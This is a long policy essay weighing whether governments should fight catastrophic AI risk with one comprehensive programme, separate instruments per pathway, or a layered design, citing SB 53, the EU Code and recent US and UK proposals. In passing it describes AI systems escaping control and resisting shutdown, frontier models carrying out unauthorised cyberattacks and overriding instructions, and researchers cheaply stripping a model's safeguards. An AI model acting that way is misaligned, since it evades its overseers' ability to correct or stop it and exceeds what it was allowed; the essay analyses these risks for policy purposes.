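# One programme or many: how to organise policy against catastrophic AI risk

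## The pathways to catastrophe and the ways to organise policy against them

Catastrophic AI harm is very large-scale death, injury or damage to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system materially contributes. Examples differ widely and include a terrorist group that makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, and a system that escapes its operators' control and that nobody manages to stop. A pathway is the causal route from an AI system's capability or failure to the harm. Policy against these harms consists of instruments, meaning individual tools with legal or practical force, such as a statute, a licence condition or a reporting duty. People who agree that governments should act still disagree about how many instruments are needed, which bodies should run them, and where on a pathway they should apply.

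The matter is still open in Washington. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the heads of six leading companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that rests largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027 with several competing proposals. However, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* forecasts more oversight rather than a sudden federal AI code.

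### How large a harm counts

Any law on catastrophic AI risk needs a threshold, and the thresholds in use differ greatly. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the largest AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The figure of 50 is a legislative choice rather than a scientific finding, and a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives it as 100.

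Researchers set other thresholds for catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on Chinese policy, uses the scale of a major natural disaster, which starts at dozens of deaths. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) adopts a threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

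Two attacks from before modern AI show how wide the gap is. The American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. Chin ranks them among the worst biological attacks in history, but on casualties alone they fall short of California's threshold. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured in the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, which is well above California's threshold but far below Chin's. So two people can both favour "a law on catastrophic AI risk" while thinking of events that differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands.

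### The pathways that frontier laws usually name

Chin describes each pathway as a chain that runs from a hazard (usually a model capability) through an event to a consequence. Policy might intervene at any link in the chain.

In one pathway to a biological or chemical attack, a developer releases a capable model or a biological design tool, and someone with bad intentions uses it to design an agent, which they must then produce and release. AI may help with some of these steps and not with others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical agents, including the known nerve agent VX. The experiment covered only design, and an attacker would still have to produce and release the agent. Chin found in 2025 that the literature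 was divided on how much chatbots alone help a would-be attacker, and thought the combination of language models with specialised biological tools was the clearer danger.

A cyberattack also starts with a capable model, but the whole chain can run inside computers and, in principle, without any human taking part. The damage depends on the target. Definitions of this pathway also differ. The California text covers a cyberattack that a model conducts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which on its face leaves out a human hacker who directs the model step by step. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, is broader. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, whether or not a human directs the model.

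Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the failure of oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system, while the EU Code emphasises losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control can be partial. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

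This is the pathway with the thinnest causal account at its extreme end. Chin's worked example of a sudden AI takeover comes from a piece of fiction, and Chin concedes that arguments for the scenario typically leave out the physical steps. The milder end no longer needs fiction, since AP reports that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. (Such an event also belongs to two pathways at once.)

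### The disputed pathways

Beyond those, there is less agreement, for example on nuclear command. The nuclear item in the California and EU texts concerns help with weapons or materials, not AI inside a state's own military systems. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that rivalry will push armed forces to automate warfare until an accident can escalate before a human has time to step in. They describe a Soviet submarine in October 1962 whose captain and political officer had both consented to fire a nuclear torpedo. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. The anecdote is a good argument for keeping people, and delay, in the decision, but it isn't evidence of how likely an AI-driven escalation is. SB 53 would not cover this risk in any case, because its definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

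There is disagreement over whether critical infrastructure is a separate pathway or only a target of cyberattacks. Somani and colleagues argue that as AI becomes embedded in essential services, a failure of an advanced model could spread disruption through them without an attacker, which is a reason to treat infrastructure separately.

Legislators disagree about whether to include mass manipulation. The EU Code lists it as a fourth specified risk, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers, while California's definition omits it. Part of the difficulty is surely in measuring the harm. If machine-made persuasion decided an election, it would gravely harm a democracy but might not cause a single death or a dollar of property damage.

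The last pathway is the slow accumulation of smaller harms. Drawing on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk, Chin sketches a case in which AI systems gradually displace human labour until people lose their incomes and then their autonomy. The historical analogue is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in value. The move to automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years. This is suggestive evidence at best, since the market recovered and nobody died. But it does show a limit in the statutory language, because a law that counts harm from "a single incident" has no obvious way to count harm spread across thousands of small incidents.

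Competition between companies or states and poor safety culture inside developers make several pathways more likely, so they are better understood as pressures than as pathways themselves. Some lists of AI risks also include them, and Hendrycks and colleagues give each its own category.

### A sector is not a pathway

A sector is a part of the economy with its own rules and usually its own regulator, such as health, finance or energy. Having each sector regulate its own AI differs from having separate rules for each pathway, though the two are easily confused. One pathway can cross several sectors. A single cyberattack campaign might hit a hospital, a bank and a power company. An engineered pathogen might begin with an AI developer's model, pass through a company that synthesises DNA to order, and end in hospital wards. One hospital could also suffer from every pathway described above.

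Health authorities and laboratory inspectors have expertise relevant to biological weapons, and cybersecurity agencies have expertise in cyberattacks, but loss of control has no sector regulator. An energy regulator can supervise how a utility uses a model, but no energy, health or finance regulator has the job of checking whether a model still inside its developer's laboratory would resist being shut down. ITPro's *Industry calls for tighter AI controls amid UK’s ‘agile’ approach to regulation* quotes a British government admission that many regulators "can struggle to enforce existing rules" on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems.

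Emergency planning has the same gap. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Governments that have assigned the problem have tended to give it to bodies or plans of general scope. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The EU's AI Office specialises in AI rather than in any one sector.

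### Three choices that the debate runs together

Much of the argument over "one programme or many" mixes up decisions that a legislature can take one at a time.

Policymakers can pass a single act for all the pathways or a separate act for each. They also have to decide how many regulators to use, which is a separate choice because a single act can divide enforcement among many agencies, and separate acts can all assign it to the same one.

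Policies also differ in where they apply control. Upstream control applies to the model or its developer before any particular use, for example through safety tests before release or protection against theft of the model. Downstream control applies where the harm would take place, as when a DNA synthesis company screens its orders or a grid operator hardens its network. Upstream control covers far fewer organisations than downstream control, which involves laboratories, utilities, banks and hospitals. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, all of them frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

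The best point to intervene varies by pathway. For a biological attack, Chin sees options both upstream and downstream: developers can limit what a design tool can do, and health authorities can make a pandemic less likely or less severe. Cyberattack is similar, with better defences midway along the pathway and damage limitation further down. Almost all the useful measures against a sudden loss of control are upstream, such as halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. Measures against a gradual loss of control are mostly downstream. The capability that causes it is general usefulness, which customers want, so little can be restricted at the source and most of the work falls to those who manage how society adopts AI. Chin concludes that focusing upstream is necessary but not sufficient.

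Upstream control does not require an AI law, because an existing department can use an old statute to act directly on a frontier model. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The paper cites the episode as a makeshift measure, and it is a poor model for policy.

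The table covers all eight combinations. SB 53, the EU AI Act and the export-control case are real, and the other entries are hypothetical.

| | Upstream: the model or its developer | Downstream: where harm would take place |
|---|---|---|
| One statute, one regulator | California's SB 53, with incident reports to one state office | One act on laboratories, DNA suppliers and grid operators, under a new agency |
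| One statute, many regulators | One act on developers, with health and cyber agencies each testing models for their own pathway | The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, under national regulators |
| Many statutes, one regulator | One act on biological design tools and another on models that can hack, both under an AI agency | One act on DNA orders and another on grid security, both under a civil-protection agency |
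| Many statutes, many regulators | Export controls on a model under the Commerce Department, beside other agencies' powers under other laws | DNA orders under a health authority, grid security under an energy regulator |

### "Horizontal" and "vertical"

Older writing on AI policy instead uses the terms "horizontal" and "vertical". In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, with the rules that China was issuing. It called regulation horizontal when one comprehensive law covers the many effects of AI, and vertical when separate laws target particular applications or types of AI. The EU leaned horizontal, with one act that sorted uses of AI into four tiers of risk, while China leaned vertical, with separate regulations for recommendation algorithms and for "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes.

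Both the EU and China mixed the two approaches. The EU left the precise technical requirements to standards bodies, and China's separate regulations shared a horizontal tool, a registry in which developers had to file their algorithms. Carnegie concluded that "neither approach can stand fully on its own", and that the better choice for a country depends on factors such as how easily its legislature can amend a law and how well its agencies coordinate.

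That advice still holds, but the terms "horizontal" and "vertical" fit catastrophic risk badly. They sort laws by the uses of AI covered, but a pathway to catastrophe may involve many uses, or none, as when a model escapes control during testing. They also do not distinguish upstream controls from downstream ones. SB 53 is neither horizontal in Carnegie's sense, since it does not address most effects of AI, nor vertical, since it does not single out any application.

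### The three positions

Advocates of a comprehensive programme want one law, or a closely joined set of laws, to cover all the pathways, usually under one lead body. Ramzanali and Lenhart's call for a new expert agency, with a remit that extends to competition and data protection, is a recent and broad version. Advocates of separate instruments want the bodies already responsible for each pathway or sector to make and enforce separate rules. The White House framework of March 2026 is close to this position, as it favours existing agencies over a new AI regulator, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Advocates of a layered design want one narrow law for frontier developers, covering several named pathways, alongside existing sector rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support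 in both American parties for bills aimed at those developers.

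## The case for one comprehensive programme

Supporters of a comprehensive programme have different worries. Lord Holmes, a British peer, worries that his country will miss the benefits of AI, while Senator Bernie Sanders worries about machines that nobody can control. They agree more about what is wrong with a piecemeal approach. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) rejects a "partial domain-specific approach" and asks for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill". Alex Sobel, the MP who chairs the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for "a comprehensive set of protections that deal with the entire AI supply chain" in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). On this view, governments should regulate AI itself, because rules that start from its separate uses or harms will always leave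 something out.

### Regulating the technology itself

Three American law professors, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, work the position out at length. By "systemic" they mean rules that apply to the technology as such, including during research and development, on top of any rules for particular applications. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

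1. AI systems pick up abilities that nobody programmed. Developers train a system on one task and find that it can do others, sometimes to their own surprise.
2. Nobody understands the inner workings well. They consist of enormous tables of numbers that even the developers can't interpret.
3. The systems act on the world through many channels, from the internet to infrastructure and robots, and increasingly they plan and carry out actions on their own.
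4. Copies are cheap. Llama 2, a model from Meta, is a file of about 140 gigabytes, which takes little more than an hour to download on a home connection.
5. The alignment problem remains unsolved, meaning that nobody knows how to make certain that a system pursues its goals while respecting human values.
6. The resulting risks run across the whole of society, from discrimination and fraud to, at worst, human extinction. Nobody can yet know how large either the risks or the benefits will be.
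7. Under that kind of uncertainty, the law should take precautions, which means overseeing the technology before it causes harm.

They conclude that legal doctrines developed for earlier technologies are poorly suited to highly capable AI, and that governments need to oversee it directly.

Arbel and colleagues open with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training a model with safeguards, and the model refused a request for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training to remove the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues concede that instructions aren't the hardest part of making a biological weapon. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the danger of an attack, but good evidence that a developer can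 lose control of a model once its file is released. A regulator who supervises only uses of AI can't step in until after that release.

The paper's claims about the technology have mostly held up. The claim about autonomous action had fairly little evidence behind it when the paper was written, and has more now that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The argument for precaution is weaker. Uncertainty about both costs and benefits doesn't by itself favour caution, since a regulator equally unsure of both could just as well wait and see. The argument depends on an asymmetry, presumably that a delayed benefit can still arrive later while some catastrophes can't be undone. That is plausible for an engineered pandemic, but much less so for unemployment or biased decisions, which the paper also lists as risks.

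This argument is also not enough to justify a single programme. Arbel and colleagues want regulation to be cohesive, but they would build it from statutes, lawsuits and international agreements. Their premises concern when control should apply, not how many laws or agencies there should be, so a legislature could accept all seven premises and still pass a narrow law on frontier developers.

### Small harms and regulatory debt

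One such argument starts from harms too small for any single regulator to treat as a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains how accumulative risk, the idea behind Chin's job-loss scenario, could end in catastrophe. Disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, job losses and other AI-driven disruptions wear down institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next. Writers on AI usually treat these harms as matters of ethics or social policy, separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh calls this the risk fragmentation problem, in which separate frameworks leave blind spots where harms accumulate.

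Suppose that ten agencies each act only when the harm in their own field reaches 10 units, and that a society can absorb 50 units in total. If each field suffers 9 units of harm, the total is 90, which is more than the society can absorb, yet no agency has acted. In Kasirzadeh's account, the harms also worsen one another, so the total damage is greater than their sum. For instance, a public that no longer trusts official statements is harder to protect during a cyberattack.

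Kasirzadeh supports the hypothesis with reasoning about systems rather than measurements, and leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. A single regulator wouldn't know where they lie either. The argument most directly supports giving someone the job of adding up the risks, which a monitoring office with no power to make rules could do.

Ramzanali and Lenhart make a different objection, that piecemeal law becomes more burdensome over time. Their December 2026 essay compares it to "technical debt", a term that dates from 1992, when the programmer Ward Cunningham had to justify to his manager the time his team spent reworking code it had already written. Programmers on a deadline take shortcuts, each feature they build on top of the shortcuts takes more work than the last, and eventually they can add nothing until they rebuild the foundations. A government runs up "regulatory debt" in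 the same way when it governs a new technology with laws it wrote for other purposes and industries.

Advocates of a single programme take American privacy law as their main example. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended a general code: no secret databases, a right to see and correct one's own records, and no use of data beyond the purpose it was collected for. Congress enacted those principles in 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. For companies it passed narrow laws, "one sector or scandal at a time". In 1988 it protected video rental records because a reporter had obtained the rental history of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. When the internet became commercial, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had to fill the gap with its general authority over unfair or deceptive conduct.

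Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the same reasoning to a popular current idea. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American broker-dealers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces securities laws that Congress passed and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. AI has no such statute or agency, so they argue that a similar body would not work. They want Congress to create their expert agency first.

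The history of privacy law shows that narrow laws can pile up for decades without turning into a general one, but not that they got in the way of one. Ramzanali and Lenhart blame a turn against regulation that began under President Carter, and without the narrow laws, a Congress in that mood might have passed nothing. Cunningham also thought some debt was a reasonable trade for a product that works today, and Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today". Their case is strongest against patches that come with no plan to replace them.

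### Why a single body?

Bodies with separate mandates leave gaps between them. The UK has at least 13 regulators whose remits touch AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British law applies to AI mainly at deployment, which puts the burden on whoever uses a system. British regulators also lack the power to test a system before release or to stop the release, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that when rules target particular sectors or uses, companies adapt and the harm moves to places with weaker monitoring. However, this white paper has no data, and Paz aims much of the criticism at laws that sort AI into tiers of risk, which comprehensive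 laws often do.

Gaps in regulation justify a single body only if dividing responsibility causes them. In Britain, that seems only partly true. Parliament has not given any regulator the power to block a release, but it could give that power to an existing one. Not all the regulators are convinced there is a problem. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the challenges in its field were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

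The case for a general mandate is stronger if some pathways to catastrophe have not yet been identified. A statute that lists biological, chemical and cyber weapons covers only the threats its drafters thought of. Arbel and colleagues' examples of surprising abilities are harmless (playing chess, reading scrambled text), but a dangerous ability could appear just as unexpectedly, and an agency with authority over the technology could respond without waiting for an amendment. The Joint Committee's inquiry is a small example of this flexibility. It began in July 2025 as a study of human rights, but its report also covered AI systems that override instructions, citing OpenAI's July 2026 security incident as evidence, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

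The strength of this argument depends on how likely such pathways are, and on whether they run through the companies that the agency watches. A danger from a small specialist model, or from the way thousands of firms use ordinary ones, might never come to its attention. Somebody also has to notice the new danger, and an agency with legal authority over everything can still test only for the dangers on its checklist.

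A single programme would also make better use of scarce experts. Testing whether a model will help with a pathogen and testing whether it will resist being shut down both require people who can run advanced models and draw out their capabilities. Few such people exist, and AI companies want to hire them too. Suppose, for illustration, that a government can hire 60 of them and that a useful team needs 20. One agency could form three teams, but if the 60 were split evenly among thirteen regulators, each would have fewer than five people, too few for a useful team.

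Pooling staff works if the scarce skill is knowledge of AI models. If it is knowledge of viruses or power grids, pooling takes specialists away from the colleagues and laboratories they need. A government can also pool staff without pooling authority. Britain's AI Security Institute, a central government body, already tests advanced models with their developers' voluntary cooperation, and other regulators could use its results. The shortage of staff is therefore a good reason for a shared laboratory but a weaker one for a single regulator, even before counting the cost of merging agencies.

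The remaining argument is that when a model starts doing damage, someone must have the power to order a halt, and everyone must know who that is. Without such an authority, governments improvise in an emergency. The US export controls that briefly took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 are an example of what the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call "presidential regulation". Ramzanali and Lenhart cite Meyer and Sitaraman's finding that such regulation is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary rulemaking.

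Anyone who argues this way has to suppose that the decision that matters in an emergency is one about the model. For a system that has escaped control, it may well be. Once an engineered pathogen is spreading, the decisions that matter belong to health authorities, whom an AI agency wouldn't command. A single authority also has to judge correctly, because nobody else can act if it hesitates. And a legislature can create the power without the programme. The Frontier Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

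### Two proposals from September 2026

On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced what is probably the harshest recent proposal from a member of Congress. WLRN's mid-September survey of AI bills listed it as announced but not yet introduced. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out three main measures.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would pause "advanced AI development" until a federal regulator was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator would be a Cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that tried to evade the law would face "the corporate death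 penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through means including international agreements and export controls.

The summary defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system might meet only the first definition, equalling people at most mental work but posing no threat to any government. The summary gives no test for what counts as a broad range, so the agency or the courts would decide how far the ban reached. The sponsors' press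 release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), adds to the uncertainty because it includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban itself, which would mean destroying them. Under the summary, developers could fix such a system by removing that ability under the agency's supervision.

In the press release, Sanders supports the bill by pointing to companies that admit they don't fully understand their technology, and Casar says that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The sponsors also note that Meta and OpenAI had both promised to halt development if a system outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and the bill would make such promises law.

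Eleven days later the UK committee, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, published its own plan. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes current law as "patchy and confused" and calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy when an AI system harms them. The bill would apply in every sector, and its demands would rise with risk, from light duties for low-risk systems to prior approval for those likely to seriously harm human rights. Everyone in the supply chain, from designer to user, would have to check for unacceptable risks. The regulator could test systems, keep them off the market, order their withdrawal, issue binding codes and order remedies in individual cases. The committee would also establish the AI Security Institute in law and require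 developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government has since responded without committing to a bill or a regulator.

Both proposals are comprehensive, but the American one is much stricter. It begins by stopping advanced development and includes prison penalties, while the British one leaves most AI on the market and calls for a law that places no unjustified burden on business. They are most alike in their treatment of the most powerful systems. According to Mondaq's account of its recommendations, the British committee would also prohibit the development of very powerful systems that may be able to evade human control. The British proposal covers more uses of AI, including employers monitoring their staff and police forces scanning faces, which Sanders and Casar's proposal does not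 address. A law can therefore be broad without being strict, and disliking the idea of a pause is not in itself a reason to reject a comprehensive law.

### Is AI too varied for one law?

The obvious objection is that AI covers too many different things for one programme. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary from the law firm Brabners, warn that a single regulator for every sector risks "a one-size-fits-all approach" and may lack specialist knowledge, because AI is used so differently in healthcare and legal services. This is a serious objection to the UK committee's plan, since a regulator that approves both diagnostic and recruitment software will know less about each than a specialist would.

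Supporters can reply that one programme could be limited to catastrophic harm. A hospital and a law firm may use the same underlying model for very different work, but whether that model would help someone make a pathogen does not depend on how either of them uses it. One body can assess that risk once and leave medical accuracy and client confidentiality to the regulators who understand them.

Another British committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons, has made a similar proposal. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control.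 It would be separate from the AI Security Institute, which would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept. The committee also lists ten weaknesses in current safeguards, including the lack of any definition of unacceptable harm. A programme limited to catastrophe needs such a definition because existing laws and research use widely different thresholds.

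The reply works, but it requires supporters to give up some of their best arguments. Kasirzadeh worries about ordinary harms that become catastrophic together, and a programme that leaves ordinary harms to other regulators recreates the blind spots. Ramzanali and Lenhart think the trouble with AI grows out of unregulated markets in data, search and cloud computing, and they would see a law confined to catastrophe as one more patch. The arguments from unnamed pathways, scarce staff and emergencies hold up much better under the narrower scope. But a limited programme that also applied only to developers would be hard to tell apart from the layered design. It would still be distinct if the same law or body also set the rules downstream, for DNA synthesis companies and power grids.

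## The case for a separate instrument for each pathway

People who favour separate instruments would give each pathway its own rule and leave that rule to a body that knows the field. Power grids already have regulators, and a commerce or health department could supervise DNA suppliers without any law on AI. The White House's *National Policy Framework Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations sent to Congress in March, is the clearest official statement of the preference for existing bodies. It says Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should instead rely on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards.

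The White House's recommendations offer little on catastrophe. The White House asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, but it proposes no duty on DNA suppliers, no new security duty on grid operators, and nothing to stop a system that escapes control. It would also bar the states from regulating AI development. So it has adopted the separate-instruments position on who should regulate, but has not proposed most of the instruments.

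The United States has since won wider support for the same preference. In September, ministers from the G20 group of large economies agreed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) at Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Under the principles, governments would apply existing sector rules "where appropriate", because sector regulators have the expertise, the enforcement tools and an understanding of the risks in context. They would add new regulation only for gaps that existing law can't adequately address. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), every G20 member endorsed the principles, which are non-binding. The Star also reports that the principles include a call for countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the agreed text contains no such call and never mentions AI by name. A government that found a real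 gap could therefore set up an AI regulator to fill it and still follow the principles.

Britain has tried this approach for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it to a long-standing preference for regulating AI at the point of use, which a 2022 policy paper summed up as "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Ministers asked existing regulators to follow common principles and to prefer guidance to new burdens. They gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, powers to police harmful content online and dropped a plan for a new body. In 2021 the government admitted that regulators might contradict one another and that overlapping remits might burden companies needlessly. ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 also raised doubts about whether rules on use were enough. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a regulator for the most advanced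 AI development, alongside specific defences against the misuse of biological design tools.

The best source for the argument from AI's variety is *AI Regulation*, by the Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy think tank. AI is a mixture of methods and applications, from chatbots to tools for designing chemical compounds, and legislators can't predict where it will go. The Stimson Center argues that two of the most discussed risks, a collapse of the job market and new biological weapons, differ so much in scale, context and method that they "should not be lumped together in a single policy framework". Specific laws, updated often, may work better. The Stimson Center also uses Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulating harm to argue for flexible rules that deal with harms as they appear, whereas supporters of a comprehensive programme use the same idea to argue for joining the rules up.

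The Stimson Center's example is an easy case, though, because job losses and pathogens have almost nothing in common and few people would want the same officials to handle both. The argument doesn't show that separate frameworks are needed for biological misuse and cyberattack, which can start with the same model from the same company.

The reason for preferring existing regulators also matters. The Stimson Center wants more regulation than the United States has now, while much of the support at Chapel Hill came from people who want less. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, telling the meeting that authorities should "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm". Taken literally, that advice would rule out most policy on catastrophic harm, including the screening of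 DNA orders, which exists to prevent an attack that hasn't happened. A government may hand a problem to an existing regulator because it expects the regulator to do very little, so a preference for existing regulators is a reason to think separate instruments would protect people only when it rests on the regulators' expertise.

### What existing bodies and downstream rules can do

A specialist in pathogens knows which genetic sequences are dangerous, and an engineer at a utility knows which machines nobody can update without stopping a power station. Older regulatory regimes also have rules that AI law hasn't yet copied. Financial regulators, for example, require firms to group their incidents to find common causes, and to set limits in advance on how much disruption they can tolerate. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined 101 AI instruments for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance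 in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* and found no equivalent of either requirement in any of them.

Existing bodies can also act sooner than a new agency, which has to hire staff, write rules and identify the companies it supervises. A financial supervisor or communications regulator already has a register of firms, a routine for contacting them and powers to punish them.

Separate instruments can also set more precise duties. If a company must check every DNA order above a certain length, an inspector can test compliance by placing a suspicious order. A general duty to manage catastrophic risk is harder to inspect because it leaves the company to decide what counts as managing it. The drawback of specific duties is that they don't cover pathways nobody has identified yet.

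The argument most directly relevant to catastrophe is that a downstream control works whatever model the attacker used. A DNA supplier that checks its orders, for example, doesn't need to know which model designed the sequence, or whether any model did. Upstream law doesn't reach a foreign developer outside its jurisdiction, a thief who has copied a model, or a person who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained numbers, or weights, are published so that anyone can run and alter it). The MIT experiment with Meta's model showed that safeguards may not survive release.

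The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can look the same whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords. Refusing every such request would make the model useless, but agreeing would sometimes help a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, in this case in the email filters and browsers that already catch phishing written by humans.

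This argument is convincing for phishing, where a filter can miss some messages without disaster. It is less convincing for requests that are clearly dangerous from their content, such as one for step-by-step help with a pandemic virus, because the model's refusal does little harm to legitimate users. The argument also assumes that a working downstream defence exists, which is true for some pathways, at least on paper.

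### Why financial regulators did well in a study of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how governments use existing regulators. They looked at nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer, and coded each provision on general-purpose AI by what it requires and how much force it has. Most of the 382 provisions they counted weren't binding law. Fifty-five were what they call enforceable soft law, meaning recommendations from a body with enforcement powers. Four documents from financial regulators, in the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, the UK and Israel, contained 15 of those 55.

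The relationship between the regulator and the firm explains these four documents. A bank that receives guidance from its supervisor knows that the supervisor will return, and can expect awkward questions if it has ignored the advice. The documents' legal bases differ. Israel's rests on law against money laundering, the Emirati one on consumer protection, the British one on operational resilience and the Korean one on ordinary supervision of financial firms. But in all four cases, the supervisor was already dealing with these firms before general-purpose AI arrived.

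That account is plausible, but the result follows partly from the method. Schwab and colleagues coded a "should" as enforceable when the body that issued it had enforcement powers. Financial regulators nearly always have them, so their guidance was bound to score well. The study also examined only the content of documents and did not measure whether banks changed their behaviour.

The study shows much less about catastrophic harm than the figure of 15 in 55 might suggest. The financial guidance governs what supervised firms do with AI. Only four of the 97 provisions in sector-specific documents are about evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. According to Schwab and colleagues, governments that take the sector route gain enforceability and speed but lose reach. Among 127 prohibitions in the whole collection, they found one on chemical, biological,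 radiological or nuclear dangers and none on offensive cyber capability.

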